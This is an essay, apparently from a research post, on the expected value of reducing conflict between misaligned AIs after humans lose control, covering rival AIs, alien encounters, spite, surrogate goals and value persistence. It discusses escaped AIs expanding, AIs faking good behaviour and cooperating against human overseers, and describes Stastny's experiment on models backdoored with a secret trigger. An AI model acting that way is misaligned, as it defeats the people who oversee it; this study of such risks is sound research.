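| Never having a rival | Perhaps not, because distant copies might develop goals of their own |

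An AI that valued each year 1 percent less than the year before would place almost no value on a galaxy it could reach in three million years. If it valued each year only one millionth less, the galaxy would keep about 5 percent of its value.

Several AIs are less likely to all stay home than a single AI is. If ten AIs shared power and each had an independent 50 percent chance of staying, the chance that all ten stayed would be about 1 in 1,000. However, one of them might stop the others from launching anything.

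Rees and Livio suggest in Scientific American that machines which did not evolve by natural selection need not be aggressive or expansionist, and might lead "quiet, contemplative lives". That may be true of most of them, but if 99 AIs stay at home and one settles a million galaxies, a traveller will nearly always meet the one that expanded. Contemplative AIs would make meetings rarer without making the expansionist ones any more peaceful. None of these writers gives a probability that an escaped AI would expand.

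### A simulation of two wary civilisations

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) warn in *A Game of Stars* that civilisations with no shared background might be unable to translate each other's messages. Each might then attack for fear that the other would strike first, a situation known as a Hobbesian trap. Kuusela and Roy (2024) simulated this trap in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*.

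The simulation has two civilisations, each with a technology level that rises along an S-shaped curve. A higher level lets a civilisation see and strike further. At each step, one civilisation chosen at random can attack, hide or do nothing. An attack on a weaker civilisation within reach always destroys it. Each civilisation sees the other's level only roughly, and hiding makes a civilisation look weaker than it is.

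A civilisation loses 1 point if it is destroyed. A "selfish" civilisation loses nothing by attacking, while a "weakly universalist" one, which would rather not destroy others, loses 0.1. The simplest civilisations assume that their opponent acts at random. More sophisticated ones assume that their opponent is rational but expects *them* to act at random.

Kuusela and Roy first varied the payoff from attacking. Attacks made up about a quarter of all actions when the attacker neither gained nor lost by them, and about half when it gained, mostly because a strong civilisation kept attacking a weak one. Attacks were rare when the attacker lost by them. The researchers then tested what a stronger civilisation does when a weaker one may be about to overtake it.

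| Cost of attacking | What the stronger side assumes about the weaker | How often the stronger side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rational and selfish | Always |
| 0.1 | Acts at random | More often as being overtaken seems likelier |
| 0.1 | Rational and prefers not to attack | Never |
| 0.1 | Rational, with a 50 percent chance of being selfish | Up to 23 percent of the time |

A rational rival that prefers peace is safe even after it pulls ahead, because it gains nothing by destroying a civilisation that can no longer threaten it. A selfish rival may still attack. If we ignore the lower weight civilisations give to later losses, a strike that reduces the attacker's payoff by 0.1 is worth making whenever it removes more than a 10 percent chance of losing 1. So a civilisation that dislikes attacking may still strike first if it doubts that its rival feels the same way.

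The stronger side never attacked when it thought the chance of being overtaken was below one half. When it thought being overtaken was very likely, it attacked 14 to 23 percent of the time, depending on what it thought its rival believed. The margin of error was almost 25 percentage points, so these figures are a poor guide to the true rate. The weaker side hid 31 to 50 percent of the time when it was unsure whether its rival preferred peace, compared with at most 8 percent when it knew that its rival did.

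The simulated civilisations cannot communicate, their attacks land instantly, and each knows where its only rival is. Two AIs meeting in space might be able to exchange messages, and others might be watching.

### Unseen witnesses

Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, argue that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that many more exist unseen. Something must have kept them all from destroying one another, so each side would have reason to expect peace. The title refers to Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, in which civilisations hide and destroy any others they find. Ou (2026) shows in *Dark Forest Theory* that the novel's two axioms do not produce this behaviour without further conditions.

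Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, calculates how far unseen witnesses weaken the case for striking first. In one example, a civilisation has found a neighbour that is certain to keep attacking it. If nobody else acts, the civilisation can expect to survive for 2.63 of three turns if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. But an unseen third party might punish the strike or help a civilisation that held back. Striking is certain to be better, whatever else the civilisation believes, only if the chance that a third party acts is at most 44.5 percent. With 200 later turns instead of two, this limit falls to 3.9 percent.

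These limits are not estimates of how likely third parties are to act. They also don't show that striking is wrong above the limit, since the third party might not care or might even approve. Third parties also matter less when they are far away. With six later turns, the limit is 39.8 percent if a third party can respond at once, but 76.8 percent if no response can arrive before the fifth turn. Between galaxies, a response could take millions of years, so it would deter only an AI that planned that far ahead.

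### Attack and defence between galaxies

Millidge, who argued that rival AIs on Earth could last indefinitely, asks in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* how much we should worry about rogue AIs in other galaxies. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, explains Millidge's analysis with the example of two neighbouring galaxies 2.5 million light years apart, each controlled by a civilisation that uses the energy of all its galaxy's stars.

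| Weapon | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Laser | Gives no warning and could destroy an Earth-sized planet in about a thousandth of a second | Can't follow a target that has moved unpredictably for five million years |
| Projectile at 90 percent of the speed of light | Can steer as it approaches | Gives up to 280,000 years' warning, and a small push makes it miss |
| Invasion fleet | Could take territory | Has to slow down, which makes it visible for thousands of years |

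A careful defender would take its stars apart and spread the material among billions of habitats that move at random. An attacker would then use up far more resources than it could hope to capture. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would make more of them by staying in its own galaxy than by invading the next one. Wiblin thinks the balance strongly favours defenders and concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, but he gives no numerical probability.

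He makes exceptions for attackers that value destruction for its own sake and for young civilisations that still live around fixed stars and planets, which would be easy targets. The essay *Colder Wars* is much more pessimistic, arguing that mutual deterrence will not work in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed. Korhonen, in *MAD with aliens?*, also reasons from the Cold War but thinks people have exaggerated at least some of the danger. In Kuusela and Roy's summary, he argues that the target might have outgrown the attacker by the time the weapons arrived, and that survivors might want revenge. The pessimistic view seems most plausible for young civilisations around nearby stars, and the optimistic one for mature civilisations in separate galaxies.

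### What would be left to bargain over

If neither side can conquer the other, they may have little to discuss. *Space settlement and the time of perils* compares distant settlements to Bolivia and Bhutan, which do not go to war because they hardly interact. In a spherical territory with a radius of 500 million light years, only about 3 percent of the galaxies lie within 5 million light years of the edge. Sending a message from the centre of one such territory to the centre of its neighbour and getting a reply would take two billion years, even ignoring the expansion of the universe.

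Bargaining is much easier at the frontier. Probes from two civilisations might reach the same empty galaxy and settle 100 light years apart. A message and its reply would take 200 years. Neither side would yet have the scattered habitats that make a mature civilisation hard to attack. They would have a galaxy to divide and good reason to avoid a fight. They could not consult home first, so the outcome would depend on the dispositions and instructions they had set out with.

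An AI that could not invade its neighbour across a settled border might still threaten to do something in its own territory that the neighbour hated, such as creating minds that suffer. The two could also trade, each agreeing to do or avoid something at home in return for a concession from the other. Wiblin notes that an AI could probably stop its neighbour from doing something with fewer resources through negotiation or trade than through war. Each side would struggle to check that the other had kept its word, because news from deep inside a territory could be hundreds of millions of years old.

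No one appears to have published a probability that two expanding civilisations would bargain if they met. Any estimate would depend on what counts as bargaining. Two AIs that agreed on a border once and never spoke again would have bargained, but with far fewer chances to come into conflict than two that traded and made threats for a billion years.

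## What the probabilities do to the expected value of reducing AI conflict

The value of conflict-reduction work depends only partly on the chance that an escaped AI will face a rival. For the work to help, any trait that developers give an AI today must last until the AI meets its rival. The two must also be at risk of a destructive conflict that the trait could prevent, and that conflict must harm something that the people doing the work care about.

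### Keeping spite out of AI systems

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) counts a general wish to do harm, vengefulness and hatred of a particular group as spite. An AI that punishes a broken promise only to deter future ones is not spiteful, because it does not want the harm for its own sake.

Spite leaves less room for a deal. In Goldstein's example of two equally matched sides, each could expect 40 percent of the resources from a war, so both preferred any split that gave each more than 40. If the two sides are AIs that each count half of whatever the other gets as a loss, war is worth only 20 to each (40 minus half of 40), and neither will accept a share below about 47. The range of splits that both prefer to war shrinks from 20 points to less than 7, so a small misjudgement of the other side's strength could be enough to start a war.

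Training could produce spite in several ways. If developers keep whichever AI scores highest against the others, an AI can succeed by lowering its rivals' scores. An AI that learns by imitating people may copy their habit of retaliating even when it does them no good. A reputation for spite can also help an AI, because others give way to an opponent that seems willing to fight even when fighting harms it. If the threat of a very harsh punishment deters everyone during training, the punishment never happens, so training never corrects the willingness to inflict it.

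Macé and colleagues suggest that developers score each AI on its own results, use fewer zero-sum contests, and filter pointless revenge out of the human examples. Testing for spite is harder, because people will still want an AI to punish some bad behaviour.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* extends this work to sadism and punitiveness. It treats such traits as parts of "personas", groups of tendencies that occur together in a model's training text, so training one trait can also produce the others. The center would prefer a misaligned AI to be indifferent to people rather than malicious, and to stay on Earth, where it would meet aliens only if they came here.

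Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes making AIs reluctant to gamble with resources, so that a misaligned one would rather accept payment for cooperating than attempt a risky rebellion. This reluctance might also discourage it from risking war with another AI, but it would not restrain an AI that was almost certain to win.

### Making failed bargaining less harmful

Another approach is to limit the damage when bargaining fails. Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a blog post a year later, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. For example, developers might design an AI to take a threat to simulate clouds as seriously as a threat against what its owners value. A blackmailer who found simulating clouds slightly easier would then make that threat. If the AI refused, the blackmailer might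 carry out the threat, but this would produce simulated clouds instead of harming what the owners value.

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves them all at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) gives the example of two AIs negotiating over the values of a joint successor. One insists on an equal say, while the other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each could keep its demand but add a clause committing it to fight without doomsday devices if talks fail. The clause would apply only if both AIs had added it. They could go further and simulate the war, then honour the result.

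These methods do not require the AIs to agree on what is fair, and neither side has to lower its demands.

### Whose losses count

In *Plan B*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Stastny (2025) said his employer, the Center on Long-Term Risk, is motivated mainly by preventing suffering on an astronomical scale. The Center therefore counts any being that could suffer. Stastny added that a misaligned AI might recover some of the value lost through misalignment by trading with distant civilisations.

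Macé and colleagues also count resources that a war would destroy, but mainly in cases where at least one of the AIs shares human values. If neither does, people have already lost those resources, so destroying them adds no further loss for someone who cares only about what humanity would have done with them.

Finnveden's 2024 agenda for Forethought counts benefits to humans, aliens with values like ours and, to a lesser extent, misaligned AIs. It points out that an AI would give up very little by sparing humanity, because the solar system is a negligible part of what the AI could reach.

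The stakes after a loss of control therefore come mostly from surviving people, minds that a conflict might cause to suffer, and aliens who want some of the same things we do.

### Two branches

The expected value of conflict-reduction work after a loss of control is the sum of two branches, one for rival AIs on Earth and one for alien civilisations:

value = P(loss of control) × (rival branch + alien branch)

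Each branch is a product of five numbers:

branch = M × T × C × S × D

M is the chance of meeting a counterpart, given loss of control. T is the chance that a trait instilled before loss of control lasts until the meeting. C is the chance that the meeting would lead to destructive conflict without the work. It combines the last two steps of the chain in the opening section. S is how much such a conflict would destroy. D is the share of that loss that the work prevents if the trait lasts.

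All the inputs in the following example are illustrative. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of rival AIs and a 50 percent chance that the trait lasts until they meet. For aliens, suppose the chance of a meeting is 95 percent, as someone who accepts SIA and expects the AI to expand might think, and the chance that the trait lasts is 1 percent. In both branches, let C be 0.2, S be 100 and D be 0.05. These three multiply to 1, so the branches are simply

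rivals: 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

aliens: 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095

Rival AIs account for 94 percent of the total, even though a meeting with aliens is three times as likely. The chance of losing control multiplies both branches equally, so it affects the value of the work but not each branch's share.

The alien branch depends less on the chance of meeting aliens than on T, the chance that the trait lasts. Lowering the chance of meeting them from 95 to 15 percent, close to the chance that others exist in Cook's main SSA result, cuts the branch about sixfold, to 0.0015. Different estimates of T could easily change it by a factor of a hundred. If the chance of meeting aliens stays at 95 percent, a T of 0.01 percent gives 0.000095, and a T of 100 percent gives 0.95, more than six times the rival branch.

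If a single AI took over without ever facing a rival, only the rival branch would drop out of the calculation, and the total in the example would fall from about 0.16 to 0.0095. Anyone confident of that outcome should therefore value the work much less, but still above zero. A single AI that had first defeated or bargained with others would still belong in the rival branch.

### When aliens would matter more

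The stakes of conflict with aliens and with rival AIs may not be equal. The table shows how much larger the stakes with aliens would have to be for aliens to matter as much as rivals, with the rival branch held at 0.15.

| Chance of meeting aliens | Chance the trait lasts | Alien branch if stakes are equal | Alien stakes needed to match rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 0.095 | 1.6 times as large |
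| 95% | 1% | 0.0095 | 16 times |
| 95% | 0.01% | 0.000095 | 1,600 times |
| 15% | 10% | 0.015 | 10 times |
| 15% | 1% | 0.0015 | 100 times |
| 15% | 0.01% | 0.000015 | 10,000 times |

One reason to assign higher stakes to conflict with aliens is that their values may be closer to ours than a misaligned AI's are. In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden guesses that we would value a benefit to a random alien civilisation about 18 percent as much as the same benefit to our own values. He gets this by assuming a one-third chance that our values are simple, in which case a third of civilisations would share them, and an overlap of 10 percent otherwise.

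If a misaligned AI's values overlapped with ours by only 1 percent, a loss to the aliens would matter 18 times as much as an equal loss to the AI. That is just enough for aliens to outweigh rivals in the second row of the table. But Finnveden's 18 percent leaves out civilisations run by misaligned AIs. If misaligned AIs ran half of the civilisations that an AI from Earth met, the average overlap would be about 9.5 percent, and rivals would once again outweigh aliens.

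The physical damage could also differ greatly. By Ord's figures, a war on Earth that delayed expansion by ten years would put only about 30 galaxies out of reach. A war with aliens that ruined 1 percent of a territory of 50 million galaxies would destroy 500,000. But a war on Earth might leave nobody able to expand, and a 1 percent chance of that would also mean an expected loss of 500,000 galaxies.

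For someone whose main concern is suffering, the gap could be even larger. An AI confined to Earth could use only one planet's resources to carry out a threat, while a mature civilisation might use those of millions of galaxies. Encounters with aliens could then account for most of the expected value, even if the trait had only a tiny chance of lasting. But rival AIs might also make commitments on Earth that they later carry out in space, so conflict between them could have similar stakes. The comparison depends heavily on whether early commitments last, and nobody has estimated how likely that is.

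### What evidential decision theory adds

Someone who follows evidential decision theory has two further reasons to care about crowded universes. The first, which also came up in the estimates of alien civilisations, is that more crowded universes contain more agents who make matching choices.

Suppose there is a 15 percent chance that the universe contains 1,000 civilisations whose choices match ours, all of which would meet others, and an 85 percent chance that we are alone. If we count every matching choice, the rival branch is 0.15 × (0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 1,000), or about 22.6, and the alien branch is 0.01 × 0.15 × 1,000, or 1.5. Rivals then matter about 15 times as much as aliens, compared with 100 times if we count only our own civilisation.

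The alien branch gains relative to the rival branch because it has value only in the crowded universe, which now gets almost all the weight. This changes the comparison as much as raising the chance of a meeting from 15 to 99 percent would, and adding more civilisations could barely change it further. Both branches also become enormously more valuable in absolute terms, provided outcomes are added up across civilisations, as total utilitarians do. But so does any other work that matching civilisations would do, such as AI alignment, so this growth is a poor reason to choose conflict reduction over the alternatives.

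The other reason comes from evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL. If we help civilisations with different values, that is evidence that some of them will help ours. Finnveden calculates that this multiplies the importance of helping a random civilisation, compared with helping only our own values, by

1 + ((1 − f) / f) × (b / a)

Here f is the average overlap between our values and theirs, a is how strongly our choices are evidence about the choices of civilisations that share our values, and b is the same measure for civilisations that do not. If f is 18 percent and b is a third of a, the result is about 2.5. Finnveden called his inputs terrible and guessed that more thought would lead him to a figure between 1.5 and 10.

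In the main example, multiplying the alien stakes by 2.5 raises the value of the alien branch from 0.0095 to 0.024. Multiplying them by 10 would raise it to 0.095, which is still below the value of the rival-AI branch.

The multiplier is larger for people who otherwise care less about aliens. With f at 1 percent and the same ratio of b to a, it would be 34. Finnveden notes in *Implications of ECL* that his range depends on our already caring a little about alien values. He thinks extending the cooperation to distant misaligned AIs would at most double the value of this work, and he doubts that we resemble such AIs closely enough for our choices to be much evidence about theirs.

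A commenter challenged the value of b, arguing that our choices might be evidence mainly about agents who share our values without being exact copies of us. If so, b would be close to zero, the multiplier would be close to 1, and ECL would give us little reason to do anything but pursue our own goals.

### Would a trait last?

How long a trait must persist depends on whom the AI system meets. The trait needs to survive the rest of training and perhaps a few generations of successor models to be present when the system meets rival AIs, but it might need to survive for 500 million years to be present when the system meets aliens.

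Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because an agent that wants something will generally try to keep wanting it. They consider two ways an AI might get its final goals. In the first, motivations that form early in training become lasting goals, and the AI then behaves well mainly to protect them. Removing spite early would help, provided that developers could predict which motivations their training would produce and what those would turn into. In the second, early training has no lasting effect, and only the final training objective and the model's built-in tendencies matter. Developers could then reduce spite by choosing a better objective, unless the model was inclined to fake good behaviour for the sake of some unrelated goal.

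Forethought warns that fine-tuning may produce a shallow fix that works only in situations developers can test. They can't test the situation that matters, in which people no longer control the AI. Large changes to a model's data or design seem more likely to produce a fix that also works in untested situations.

Stastny's experiments provide some evidence that developers can influence a misaligned AI without fully correcting it. His team trained three open models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions, unless the request contained a secret trigger. Then, without using the trigger, they trained the models to prefer refusals over answers, and useless answers over useful ones. When they used the trigger again, the models gave far fewer highly harmful answers and often gave useless ones instead. Ordinary training to refuse had barely any effect.

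The idea came from a sillier test, in which a model learned to say "MEOW MEOW MEOW" in response to a trigger. After further training to answer everything else in lower case, one version wrote the meows in lower case about half the time.

The researchers had deliberately made these small models misaligned, and they tested only one round of correction. Stastny expected that repeating the cycle many times would make a model resistant. That matters because companies retrain their models often, and an escaped AI might continue the retraining. Members of the audience also asked why this was not simply alignment research. Stastny had some sympathy with this view. If developers can reliably change what a misaligned AI does, they may also be able to stop it being misaligned, which would reduce the need for a backup plan.

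A trait is much less likely to last until a meeting with aliens. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, builds two models around the idea that the further away the future is, the harder it is to affect predictably. If a trait has a constant one-in-a-million chance of disappearing each year, the probability that it survives 500 million years is e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. For that probability to reach even 2 percent, the yearly chance must be no more than about one in 128 million.

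The 1 percent figure in the example is therefore best understood as an estimate of the chance that the trait becomes permanent. It could come from a 50 percent chance that the trait survives the first few years and a 2 percent chance that the AI then finds a way to fix its values more or less for good. Bostrom thought that a singleton might be stable forever, while Ord expects values to drift. An AI might also change its goals deliberately, for instance to bargain better, or it might merge with rivals that never had the trait.

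Some benefits could come before an AI meets a rival AI or an alien civilisation. Forethought thinks it reasonably likely that an AI would spare humanity as part of a trade with civilisations it could only reason about. The AI would make that decision soon after taking power, so a cooperative disposition might need to last only a few years. Finnveden also suggests preventing bad early decisions, which are easier to influence because they are closer in time. If an AI makes an irreversible commitment in its first year, the consequences may last far longer than the trait that led to it.

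### Would capable AIs avoid conflict anyway?

A very capable AI should be good at finding alternatives to a war that would hurt it. In the opening section, an AI with a strong arsenal could not prove its strength without teaching its opponent how to defeat it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's analysis of conflict, by Jesse Clifton and colleagues, describes a solution in which each side lets a copy of the other inspect its secrets and report back only what the two sides need to reach a deal. They could then hold a lottery with the same odds of winning as the war, or build a joint successor to enforce a treaty, as the AIs do in *AI 2027*.

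Clifton and colleagues give three reasons why this might fail:

- **Pressure of time.** Building a more transparent successor may be slow, and an AI that stopped to do it could fall fatally behind.
- **Abilities that arrive in the wrong order.** Early AIs might be able to start a devastating war before they can inspect one another or redesign themselves.
- **Limits on computation.** The only way to learn how willing a vast civilisation is to fight might be to simulate it, at great expense.

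Time pressure and missing abilities mostly affect rivals on Earth soon after people lose control. Alien civilisations would have had ages to solve those problems, but the limits on computation might still affect them.

Better inspection and firmer promises also do not prevent two AIs from making incompatible demands, because each may have to commit before it knows what the other has done. Clifton and colleagues suggest a series of fallbacks, in which a clash between commitments leads to another round of bargaining under different rules.

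Conflict may also not leave the AI that starts it worse off. A purely spiteful AI gains whatever its opponent loses, and an unforgiving one would rather punish its opponent forever than accept less than it asked for. Clifton and colleagues think such extreme preferences are unlikely, but milder versions would make the other causes of conflict more dangerous.

DiGiovanni thinks AIs will probably adopt safe Pareto improvements without help, though he is not overwhelmingly confident. He worries that people or early AIs will rule them out by accident. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. Letting the AI adopt one when no human is left to ask would solve the problem at little risk. DiGiovanni has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about these methods, so he plans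 to test them for such mistakes and write a checklist for developers.

C should be lower if AIs would solve most of the problem themselves. For example, if they would avoid nine out of ten destructive conflicts without help, C would fall from 0.2 to 0.02 and the rival branch from 0.15 to 0.015. If they would avoid those conflicts only once they were mature, the reduction would apply to the alien branch instead.

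### Work on AI that people still control

The same effort might achieve more if it went into AIs that stay under human control. *Comparing Alignment to other AGI interventions* (Soto, 2024) gives a simple model of this choice, building on unpublished work by Hjalmar Wijk and Tristan Cook. The model divides agents by whether they share our values and whether they are cooperative, then calculates how much a little more work on alignment or cooperation would improve the outcome, judged by our values.

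If agents are equally likely to meet others with any values, the model implies that work on cooperation should focus on whichever kind of AI is more likely to exist. For example, if there is an 80 percent chance that our AI will share our values, making it more cooperative in that case is worth four times as much as an equal improvement in the case where it is misaligned. Soto adds that meetings might not be random, and that agents with similar values may trade with one another more often.

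Macé and colleagues' point about destroyed resources is also a reason to focus on AIs that share our values. If a war destroys half of such an AI's resources, we lose half of something we wanted, whereas we may lose almost nothing in the same war between misaligned AIs. People who still have control can also take their time. Clifton and colleagues hope that these people and their AIs could at least start with bargaining habits good enough to avoid a disastrous early commitment.

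On the other hand, people in control of an AI could retrain it if they noticed that it was spiteful. Macé and colleagues therefore expect work on spite to make the most difference where alignment fails, because nobody could correct the AI later. In the formula, D would be higher after a loss of control. If D were more than four times as high for misaligned AIs, that difference would outweigh the advantage in Soto's example.

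### Ways the work could backfire

D could also be negative. An AI known to be less spiteful might get worse offers, because others would no longer fear its revenge. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, since other AIs may not notice the difference or may have already fixed their strategies. If the AI is misaligned, its losses in bargaining may not matter to us. They think reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

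Improving AIs' ability to make commitments carries a bigger risk. Clifton and colleagues warn that a partial improvement could make things worse. An AI whose threats become more believable may make more of them, and it has to carry out those that fail. Two AIs that could commit and inspect each other perfectly might have little reason to fight.

Safe Pareto improvements can similarly tempt an AI to demand more. If failure would do less harm, the AI may demand 60 percent where it would have demanded 50, much as people with insurance may take less care. The other side might foresee this and refuse to take part. DiGiovanni wants each AI to make the same demands it would have made if the other had not taken part, and is still working out exactly what that requires.

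A near miss in training could be worse than no attempt, because an AI that understood human values perfectly but pursued their opposite would be far more dangerous than one that maximised paperclips. OpenAI made a small mistake of this kind while fine-tuning GPT-2, when a coding error reversed the reward and pushed the model towards text that people rated badly. AIs that cooperate more easily might also act together more easily against people who still had some control.

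Researchers are not sure which traits to aim for. Stastny said he was very uncertain what properties a misaligned AI should have, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* included research on when interventions reliably reduce the risk of vast suffering. Preventing malice seems among the safer choices. *A Case for Model Persona Research* argues that it would probably reduce the risks of both existential catastrophe and vast suffering.

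Even a modest chance of backfiring lowers the expected value considerably. Suppose a project has a 60 percent chance of preventing 5 percent of the losses and a 40 percent chance of adding 5 percent to them. Its expected D is 0.6 × 0.05 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.01, a fifth of its value in the main example. That would cut the rival branch from 0.15 to 0.03, almost as large a proportional reduction as in the alien branch when the chance of meeting anyone falls from 95 to 15 percent.
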